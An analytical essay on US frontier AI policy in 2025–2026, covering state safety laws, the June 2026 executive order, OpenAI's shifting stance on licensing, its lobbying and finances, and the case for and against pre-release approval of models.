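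In December, Trump tried again to curb state regulation, this time with an executive order. A president cannot repeal a state law by himself, so the administration also went to court. According to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination.

### What California, New York and Illinois required

States continued to pass AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and later amended it. The Illinois legislature had passed its own bill, SB 315, by 29 May 2026, five days before Altman's meetings in Washington (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

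The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) called a "core regulatory template". They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure Biden had used, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Altman and OpenAI had preferred to measure models' capabilities instead.

The California, New York and Illinois laws focus on catastrophic risks. The Illinois bill defines these as risks that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing such risks, and must publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours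 in New York and Illinois. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, while New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations.

None of the three states issues licences or can refuse permission for a release. If a developer finds that its new model is somewhat useful for making a chemical weapon, but its framework treats that level of risk as acceptable, it can publish its assessment and release the model. The state can punish it for hiding the risk or for breaking its own framework, but not simply for having a lax framework.

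California's law can require very little, according to Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who works on AI risk. His *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) gives the example of xAI, which complies by publishing a "barebones" framework that covers its safety practices in general terms. Illinois tried to fix this kind of problem by adding a yearly independent audit, which becomes mandatory in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Bullock doubted that the audits would work because developers choose and pay the auditors, the law gives little detail about who is qualified, and auditors may end up competing to cause their clients the least trouble.

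Still, lawmakers estimated that the three states made up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers also usually release the same model everywhere, so they gain little from writing a safety framework for California and ignoring it elsewhere. By the summer of 2026, the states had therefore made disclosure close to a national norm. Someone drafting a federal bill could copy laws that companies already obeyed, but would have had to design a licensing system from scratch.

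### How approval came back in the spring of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company gave it only to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street firms about it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also had strong hacking abilities, added to the worry in Washington, according to Washington Technology.

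On 4 May the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering a government review process for new models. White House officials had told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the plans the week before, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026) described the oversight in the *Times* report as *required* and called it a sharp reversal. Two days after the *Times* report, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that future models which might create vulnerabilities should come out "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026).

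Taken literally, Hassett's words described pre-release approval, and they came from a Republican White House. OpenAI had at least a month's notice of the idea before Altman went to Washington to argue against it.

The order that the White House drafted was much milder, although some reports at the time suggested otherwise. Quartz (2026) wrote that it "would have required" companies to give the government previews of their models. But the leaked text, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, invited developers to give the government access for up to 90 days and stated that nothing in the section authorised compulsory licensing or preclearance. The widely repeated story of a mandatory 90-day review seems to combine the compulsory reviews that officials had discussed with the voluntary 90-day window in the draft. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules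 for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that some of the people negotiating the order pushed to make the process mandatory, but it is voluntary in the leaked draft.

Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had talked him out of it. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks feared voluntary vetting would work as a de facto licence and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

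The legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein thought this was a mistake but took the objections seriously. Ninety days is a long time in this industry. They cited Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who had pointed to a recent three-month period in which companies released six models, and they doubted that the government had enough testers to handle that many. But they thought that without a published process, the government would get access through private channels, on terms officials set case by case, and the White House would have to improvise in an emergency.

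Others on the right disagreed with Sacks. Days before the cancelled signing, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservatives had urged the president to require testing of advanced models. Bessent was reportedly among the officials who wanted the order signed.

### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump signed a revised version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, without a ceremony. Most of it concerns computer security. It directs agencies to strengthen military and civilian network defences, and sets up a clearinghouse under the Treasury where government and industry can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. It also directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

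The part about releasing models gives several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA would decide, after consulting other officials and using a classified set of tests. If the model qualified, the developer could give the government access to it, and together they would choose "trusted partners" to receive it early and use it to protect critical infrastructure.

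Under the text, the government would have access for up to 30 days before a model's release to those trusted partners. Many news reports instead described the period as 30 days before the public release. If a company planned to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government could get access in early August, about two months before the public.

The classified tests measure only hacking ability. A model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the framework, even though Altman cited biological weapons as a reason for licensing in his 2023 Senate testimony. The order also includes no passing score, no penalty for not participating, and no instructions for what happens if officials find something alarming.

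The signed order changed little from the leaked draft in those 12 days. The main changes were a shorter access period and a larger role for the commerce secretary in designing the framework. Both versions contain the same sentence disclaiming any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." Sacks had worried about licensing, but on paper his main gain was an access period 60 days shorter.

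That sentence is weaker than some of the coverage suggests, because it means only that the order does not authorise a licence. It does not forbid one, and Congress could create one at any time. An analysis in Just Security argued that the order ruled out an "FDA for AI" while building what a compulsory system would need, in particular a government test for when a model has become dangerous. Sacks feared something close to this, whereas the author of the analysis regretted that the tests were not binding.

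Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order a step in the right direction but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

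### Which proposals was Altman opposing?

Rozen and The Next Web reported that Altman would argue against pre-release approval, but neither named a bill, and OpenAI does not seem to have named one either. The table lists the main candidates and, for comparison, Trump's order.

| Proposal | Date | Condition for releasing a model | Veto? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | September 2023 | The developer holds a licence | Yes |
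| Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill (S. 2938) | September 2025 | The developer takes part in government testing | Not over a bad result |
| Hassett's suggestion | May 2026 | The model is "proven safe" | Yes, by implication |
| Letter from Bannon and others | May 2026 | The model undergoes mandatory testing | Unclear |
| Executive Order 14409 | 2 June 2026 | None | No |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (draft) | 4 June 2026 | The developer publishes a report on the model | No |

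Hassett's suggestion most closely matches what Altman said he opposed, because it was recent, came from the White House, and involved actual approval. But Trump's order had disclaimed the idea the day before Altman's meetings, so by then the risk to OpenAI was that Congress would take it up.

The nearest thing to it in Congress was the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and model weights. They could not deploy such a model without complying, and the fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day.

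The two senators had backed away from the licence they wanted in 2023. Under their bill, the department would give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them. It would set no pass mark and could not reject a model because of its test results, so a company that cooperated fully could release its model even if it did very badly on the tests.

In practice, the bill might have given officials some power to delay a release. It bans deployment until the developer has complied, but it sets no deadline for the testing and does not say when a developer has done enough. If the department kept asking for more data, a cautious company would probably wait. OpenAI's June paper would prevent such delays by letting a developer release its model if the testers did not finish in time.

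The bill also pointed towards later approvals. Within 360 days, the energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on "licensing requirements". The programme would also have to develop options for "potential nationalization" if artificial superintelligence seemed likely. A company that wanted to rule out licensing had good reason to oppose the bill, even though the bill itself would not have created a licence. The idea had some other Republican support, since a much broader draft from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office includes an evaluation programme and an obligation to participate under the same headings.

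The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is a less likely target. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page draft on 4 June, the day after Altman's meetings, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). People in Washington had been expecting it, so OpenAI may have known roughly what it would contain. But the draft had no approval requirement for Altman to object to.

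The draft would create a licence for auditors rather than developers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would license independent organisations to check whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are good enough. Developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and federal and state attorneys general could seek court orders to stop violations. A court could therefore act against a developer that published no report, but under the draft, a model's danger alone would not be grounds for blocking it.

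Bullock found no clear consequence for a company that failed an audit, which is what a veto needs most. CAISI could punish a company for refusing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but if the auditor concluded that the company's precautions were inadequate, the company might not have to do anything about it.

The draft is less strict than OpenAI's proposal from that same week on government testing of models, which would stay voluntary, but stricter on audits, which would take place every six months instead of once a year. Its three-year preemption would apply to state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models, and Bullock expected courts to apply that phrase to more than the three frontier safety laws. He considered the draft the best federal framework proposed so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from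 Texas, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his Commerce Department forbade Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. The department cited a security vulnerability and used export controls, which normally govern what companies may sell abroad. Bullock explained that in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public altogether, and he called it a de facto licensing regime. Because none of the proposals in the table was law, the department used powers not designed for AI models, and Anthropic lacked the procedural protections that a licensing statute would normally give a company.

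## How far do OpenAI's business interests explain both positions?

OpenAI's business interests explain many details of its 2026 proposal, but they don't explain the timing of its change in position well. The company seems to have stopped asking for licences by August 2024, more than a year before it removed the cap on its investors' profits and almost two years before it filed to list its shares.

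### Would a licence have protected OpenAI?

In the week of the May 2023 hearing, the newsletter Understanding AI warned that a licensing regime could "cement the dominance" of established companies such as Google and OpenAI, because start-ups would struggle to develop foundation models of their own. It did not claim that Altman intended this effect. Marcus had warned of the same danger, regulatory capture, at the hearing.

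The argument rests on fixed costs. Suppose that getting a licence costs $20 million in tests, security work and legal fees. OpenAI, which by its own account reached $1 billion in revenue within a year of launching ChatGPT, would spend 2% of that. A start-up that had raised $50 million would spend 40% of its money before it had anything to sell.

Open-source developers have a further problem, because they can't recall published weights if they lose their licence. On the day of the hearing, Stability AI, which makes openly available image generators, sent the Senate a letter in favour of open models. The letter appears in beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing* alongside coverage of the session. Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, called concentration of power the main risk in AI, according to Contrary Research. A licence that few companies could get would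 add to that concentration, though he was not talking about licences.

In Altman's defence, he asked for small developers to be exempt. GeekWire (2023) reported that he told Senator Booker there should be "incredible scrutiny on us and our competitors" and that any new rules should "preserve that fire" among start-ups building their own models. Pirate Wires (2023) also understood him to want a licence for companies like Google and OpenAI and, ideally, none for smaller open-source developers.

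But the exemption would have ended about when a start-up began to threaten OpenAI. So the critics were probably right that licensing would have protected incumbents, although the danger could still have justified it.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, had nearly the opposite complaint, that Altman's suggestions did not go far enough. She thought they should include limits on police use of AI and on biometric data, and she noted that he gave no sign of slowing down ChatGPT. If she was right, OpenAI benefited by proposing strict rules for future systems while it kept selling current ones.

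### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

Five weeks after the hearing, TIME published evidence that OpenAI had been trying to soften a law that would have applied to its existing products. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) drew on documents TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The documents concerned drafts of the EU's AI Act, which places its heaviest requirements, including transparency, traceability and human oversight, on "high risk" systems.

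Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022. According to the official record, they were concerned that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high risk by default. In September, OpenAI followed up with a seven-page white paper. It wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but accepted that others could use the model in high-risk ways.

The white paper recommended scrapping an amendment that would have classed a system as high risk if its text or images could pass for human work. OpenAI thought a separate duty to label such material was enough. It also wanted exceptions for some uses in schools and workplaces, such as drafting exam questions for a person to select from. It asked that developers be allowed to make quick safety updates without first going through a potentially lengthy official assessment.

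The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June 2023 left out the amendment and did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high risk. Instead, it gave foundation model developers a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models, so the documents can't show how much OpenAI influenced the result.

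An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company wrote the paper at the request of EU policymakers. The spokesperson added that the draft law had "evolved substantially" since then and that OpenAI supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

The documents don't show Altman contradicting himself. The white paper came eight months before his testimony and concerned GPT-3, for which he never proposed a licence. He was also open about his dislike of the Act. In May 2023 he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply, and later said it had no plans to leave.

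Still, OpenAI resisted a binding rule for its existing products while Altman recommended a stricter one for future ones. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up the white paper as "trust us to self-regulate". The request about updates closely resembles one in the June 2026 paper, so the company's position on this point barely changed in four years.

### A larger company with closer rivals

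Altman told senators in 2023 that a nonprofit governed OpenAI. The business was a "capped profit" company, set up in 2019, that limited how much investors could earn. Altman also told Senator Kennedy that he held no equity in OpenAI, which makes personal profit a weak explanation for his testimony. Marcus was unimpressed by the structure and told the senators that OpenAI was "largely beholden to Microsoft". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told CNBC that Microsoft's interest was noncontrolling.

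OpenAI replaced this arrangement on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business and can replace them at any time. When the change took effect, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and current and former employees and other investors the remaining 47%. These are ordinary shares that rise in value with the company, without a cap. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price grows more than tenfold over 15 years. The nonprofit that is supposed to put the mission first therefore also has a large financial interest in the company's growth.

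OpenAI's revenue grew from $1 billion a quarter at the end of 2024 to $2 billion a month in March 2026, when the company announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026). On 8 June, five days after Altman's meetings in Washington, it filed confidentially for a stock market listing. Ghaffary and Lipschultz (2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*, added that OpenAI had reportedly missed some internal revenue and user targets. In February, the company had told investors that it planned to spend about $600 billion on infrastructure by 2030.

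OpenAI also had operating losses of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and more than $10.9 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). A company losing this much depends on investors, who would want to know whether a government could stop it from selling its next model.

Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI by some measures. Investors valued Anthropic more highly in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic reported revenue of about $17 billion against OpenAI's $10 billion, though the two have historically counted revenue differently, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). By then OpenAI had postponed its listing until 2027 and was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

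Chinese developers were also competing by publishing model weights that anyone could download. At the May 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Budd worried that developers would build on accessible Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Altman agreed that America had to lead in both open and closed models, according to Tiber Creek Group (2025). An American licensing requirement would not bind developers in China, so customers tired of waiting for OpenAI's next model could switch to a Chinese one.

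Reuters reported during Altman's June visit that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits by slowing the release of new models or forcing companies to change how their products perform.

OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about 14% a month. If all of that growth came from new models, and an approval rule had delayed each one by a month, OpenAI would have earned roughly $8.7 billion in the third quarter instead of $10 billion. The loss would probably have been smaller than that $1.3 billion, because price cuts also brought in customers. But it could have been larger if customers had left for a competitor whose model had already been approved.

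### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and nearly $3 million in 2025, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. It spent $1.02 million in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026) and a record $1.2 million in the second (Quartz, 2026).

These are small sums for the industry. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.53 million, Microsoft about $5 million and Google about $6.5 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI was taking in $2 billion a month, which is more than its half-year lobbying budget every hour. The totals also cover everything OpenAI wanted from Washington, including support for Stargate, its plan for a huge network of data centres, so they are poor evidence about model approvals in particular.

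Much larger sums went into elections, and the money most clearly tied to OpenAI came from individuals. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million pledged by backers including Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported that it aimed to help friendly candidates in both parties and oppose politicians it saw as holding back the industry.

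Brockman and his wife Anna each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to election filings cited by Gizmodo. Together they gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. Their firm also has a direct interest in OpenAI because it co-led the company's March 2026 funding round.

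On 1 June 2026, two days before Altman's meetings, OpenAI tried to distance itself from this political spending. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded committee. It described Brockman's support for Leading the Future as personal and said that OpenAI did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations".

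Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* argued that this left things out. Lehane was one of several people who advised on setting up the network. Nathan Leamer, who runs the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future and OpenAI both denied that OpenAI had given any money, and OpenAI said Lehane was no longer involved.

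Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman and his wife, though "corporate funders" would not normally describe a married couple. Build American AI does not have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't settle the question from public filings. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) names OpenAI and Altman among those who together gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. That total combines companies and individuals, so it doesn't measure OpenAI's own giving.

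Seven OpenAI employees donated more than $215,000 to a super PAC on the other side, Guardrails Alliance, which backs candidates who favour tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. The Brockmans had given more than a hundred times as much to Leading the Future. But if Brockman's donations counted as OpenAI's policy, the employees' donations would have to count too, and the company would be supporting both sides.

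### Why give up a rule that protects the leader?

If a licence would have protected OpenAI from competition, the company's decision to stop supporting one needs an explanation. The usual explanation is that the protection lost its value. By 2026, OpenAI's main rivals were Anthropic and Google, which could easily afford a licence, and Chinese developers, who would not need one. A licence had also become more of a burden, because it might have delayed OpenAI's next product, whereas in 2023 it would have applied to some future system.

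The timing fits this explanation poorly. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had not yet fallen behind Anthropic, so a licence should have been worth more to it then than in 2026. Yet the company had already gone quiet about licences. The listing and the new share structure came later still, so they can't have caused the original change, though they may have given OpenAI reasons to keep opposing approvals.

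A more cynical theory fits the dates better. Asking for a licence in 2023 earned Altman a lot of goodwill and placed no burden on OpenAI, because Congress had no bill ready and the threshold was above GPT-4. When a specific law would have bound the company, as in Brussels in 2022 and California in 2024, OpenAI opposed it or tried to weaken it.

OpenAI's actions in Illinois don't fit this theory well. In 2026 the company endorsed SB 315, a specific bill that requires audits. According to Transformer, it had earlier supported a different Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability, and it switched in the weeks after employees said they were disappointed. OpenAI's financial interest in avoiding lawsuits can't have changed much in those weeks. The company also has a business interest in keeping researchers who could easily find work at a competitor, but that interest pushed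 it towards stricter rules.

### What would self-interest predict about tests and audits?

A company that wanted as little regulation as possible would ask for voluntary tests, protection from lawsuits and an end to state laws. OpenAI asked for roughly that in March 2025. But in June 2026 it asked for compulsory tests and audits, even though it could have settled for the voluntary tests in Trump's order.

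But compulsory tests can also serve a large developer. Mowshowitz thought an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block a release "actively helps frontier labs". The government's scientists may find a flaw that the company missed, and a good report would reassure customers. Rivals would have to take the same test. An audit that costs a few million dollars hardly matters to a company with OpenAI's revenue, and one federal rulebook would be cheaper to follow than several state ones. OpenAI may also have feared stricter rules, given Hassett's remark about drug approvals a month earlier.

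OpenAI's self-interest is clearest in the parts of the plan that affect timing. The testers' deadline, the lighter treatment of small updates and the lack of a veto all protect its release schedule. The duties OpenAI accepted, such as publishing the test results and protecting whistleblowers, could embarrass it or cost it money but would not delay a product.

### Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta

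Microsoft's interests are the closest to OpenAI's because it owns over a quarter of the company. Its record is also the closest. In Europe, Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply AI to a high-risk use rather than on the developers of general-purpose models. That would move much of the cost of compliance to their customers. At the May 2025 hearing, Microsoft's Brad Smith also supported federal reviews but opposed preapproval, a position close to what OpenAI proposed a year later.

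Meta had more to lose from Altman's 2023 licensing proposal than OpenAI did. It released its Llama 2 model for public download that summer, so a licensing requirement would have caused it the same problem it posed for other open-source developers. Meta also spent far more on lobbying than OpenAI. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any large technology company. As with OpenAI, we can't tell from the total what Meta asked for on model approvals.

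Anthropic is the most useful comparison. It sells similar products to similar customers and filed for a listing a week before OpenAI did, so a delayed release would hurt it similarly. Yet its June 2026 plan would let the government block a model that failed its tests. Business interests could still explain this if Anthropic was ahead by then and wanted the protection that critics had once accused OpenAI of seeking, or if its customers pay partly for its reputation for caution. Both may be true, but if commercial pressure alone decided these positions, the two companies should have agreed about the veto.

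## Is approval before release better or worse than testing without a veto?

A veto is most useful when the government's tests are accurate and developers often ignore warnings. If the tests raise many false alarms, or developers follow good advice anyway, a veto mainly delays safe models. Researchers have argued about approval since 2023, and much of their disagreement is about how well a government could test and what developers would do with the results.

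### The case for a veto

Two months after Altman testified, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, made an early and detailed case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023). They reserved licences for "the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, which is close to what Altman had told Senator Hirono.

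Anderljung and colleagues described two points at which a government could require a licence. A deployment licence covers the wide release of a new model and resembles the rules in other dangerous industries. They thought a development licence, which applies earlier, could complement it, because someone might steal or leak a model before its release. A test just before release comes too late to prevent that, whether or not the testers have a veto.

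Approval also puts the burden of proof on the company. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), a study of a drug-style regulator for AI, Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as minimum experiments combined with a licence that depends at least partly on them. A company that can't sell its product until it has good evidence will start collecting that evidence early. If the results are inconclusive, the product stays off the market, whereas without a veto it is released. For irreversible harms, such as an engineered epidemic, this may be the most important difference between the two schemes.

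Developers may also ignore a warning for poor reasons. A company keeps the revenue from an early release, but most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on other people, and a court can't collect more than the company owns. So even a well-informed developer may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed design for approval, names Jason Matheny and Altman among the idea's supporters. Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the Senate that the country needed a licensing regime and "certain guarantees of security" before companies deploy their models. For Altman's support, the paper cites his written answers of June 2023.

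### The objections and the replies

The most common objection to approval before release is that it causes delay. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a review that took as long as a drug review could outlast the model's commercial life. Delay also reduces safety if the new model is better than the old one at finding security flaws or refusing harmful requests.

One reply is to start the review earlier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that companies first notify the government of large training runs, later submit risk assessments for them, and perhaps eventually need approval to begin them. Regulators already approve rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments in advance. According to the proposal, sharing a risk assessment would add little work, because companies plan these expensive runs for a long time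 and assess the risks anyway. This is a good answer to concerns about paperwork, but companies would still have to wait after training while the finished model is tested.

The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines the technical and institutional feasibility of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, warns that licensing could burden developers with fewer resources, impede useful safety research and consolidate power among a few rich companies. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to the other three approaches. OpenAI's 2026 plan relies on disclosure and auditing, so it is open to the same objection that critics made to the licence Altman proposed.

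A company gains more from influencing an official who can veto a competitor's release than from influencing one who can only write a critical report. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the agency to publish its reasons and by limiting how soon officials can take jobs at the companies they regulate. Guha and colleagues also thought that careful design could reduce these problems to varying degrees, though no design is likely to remove the incentive.

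Thresholds that go out of date quickly, as one set at GPT-4's level would have, are a more manageable problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that Congress let an agency write flexible rules and revise them. Congress would have to delegate that power clearly, because federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law after a 2024 Supreme Court decision. Compulsory testing needs a threshold too, but a bad one does less damage than it would under approval, because a harmless model caught by mistake has to be tested but doesn't have to wait for permission.

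The same work addresses a US-specific objection that licensing software might violate the constitutional protection of free speech. It argues that requiring approval would be lawful even if the First Amendment covers language models, because a licensing procedure gives developers who disagree with a decision enough legal safeguards. An informal veto, which can develop from government advice, would offer fewer safeguards.

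Opponents also predict that developers would leave. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists among the risks of regulation that development and adoption move elsewhere when a country imposes prescriptive licensing, approval or disclosure rules. Because this includes disclosure rules, the prediction also counts against OpenAI's plan, although less strongly.

How easily a company could avoid a licence by moving abroad depends on what the licence covers. A Swiss drug company needs American approval to sell in America, wherever its laboratories are. A licence to deploy AI models would likewise apply to any company that wanted American customers, but a licence to train them would be easier to avoid by moving. A Hoover Institution paper makes a similar distinction between regulating how people use AI and regulating its development. It argues that many countries and institutions develop frontier AI,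 that the knowledge is public, and that no single country can limit what capabilities exist.

Any national scheme has a serious problem once a foreign developer publishes a dangerous model's weights. American testers could neither stop people from downloading them nor advise a developer who wasn't listening. Regulation can still help if the most capable models come from a few American companies, because holding one back for six months gives hospitals and power companies that time to prepare. China's internet regulator also makes companies register public chatbots before launch. In practice this works much like approval, though the reviewers concentrate on political content, and Chinese companies have continued to develop strong models under it.

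The remaining objection to required approval is that governments don't know enough. According to Stanford HAI's summary, licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for the tests, which would take months or years to establish. *Position* (2024), a paper on the research and staff that AI governance needs, warns that gaps in tools and talent can make regulation counterproductive. Supporters of approval can correctly answer that a tester without a veto needs the same scientists and tests, but a company can disregard that tester's advice if it is mistaken, which it couldn't do with a refusal.

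### What drugs, aircraft, reactors and cars teach

Supporters of approval often point out that other dangerous industries already have it. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) goes further, stating that every other safety-critical technology has a certification regime for deployment. It argues that without one, regulators can act only after harm occurs, and insurers can't price the risk.

Drug regulation provides a strong historical example of what a veto can do. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), received an application to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in Europe. She had no proof that it was dangerous, but she found the company's safety data inadequate and kept asking for more. The drug turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. If her role had been purely advisory, the company would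 probably have sold the drug in the United States.

The law at the time also let a company go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require the agency's explicit approval for a new drug. OpenAI's proposal resembles the earlier rule because it lets a company release its model if the testers run out of time.

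But a drug is easier to judge than a model. It has a fixed formula, and its maker seeks approval for a stated use. Carpenter and Ezell thought that simply copying drug regulation would fit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, the risks can spread from one place to another, and responsibility is divided among many actors. Suppose an agency approves a model as a chatbot, and a customer then connects it to a laboratory's ordering system. Nobody has tested that combination, and it isn't obvious who should test it.

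*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* explains that the Federal Aviation Administration approves an aircraft design and then separately approves the manufacture of duplicates. Manufacturing approval matters less for AI, because copies of a model are exact. But developers revise their models far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft, so design approval matters more.

Aviation also shows that a regulator with a veto can still approve an unsafe product if it doesn't understand it. The FAA had the power to keep the Boeing 737 MAX from carrying passengers. But it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and its staff did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator that relied on developers to explain their models could make the same mistake.

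Nuclear regulation offers a useful method called the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a plant is acceptably safe. It suits AI because the regulator doesn't have to list every hazard in advance, and the 2025 proposal for approving training runs would use it. However, engineers understand how a reactor can fail and can estimate the probabilities. Nobody has an equally good theory of how a frontier model fails, so a company could write a persuasive safety case that was wrong. A model is also harder to contain than a reactor because a thief can copy its weights.

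Cars are a dangerous technology that the US regulates without requiring approval before sale. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The government sets the standards, crash-tests cars and publishes the results, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes. It can also order a recall. This system falls between Altman's two positions because it has binding standards and lets the government act after release, but doesn't require permission beforehand. It works for cars partly because one crash hurts few people and regulators can spot a defect from the first cases. It would also work for AI fraud or bad medical advice, but it would work poorly for a model that can help someone start an epidemic, because the first case could harm many people.

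### An invented example with 210 models

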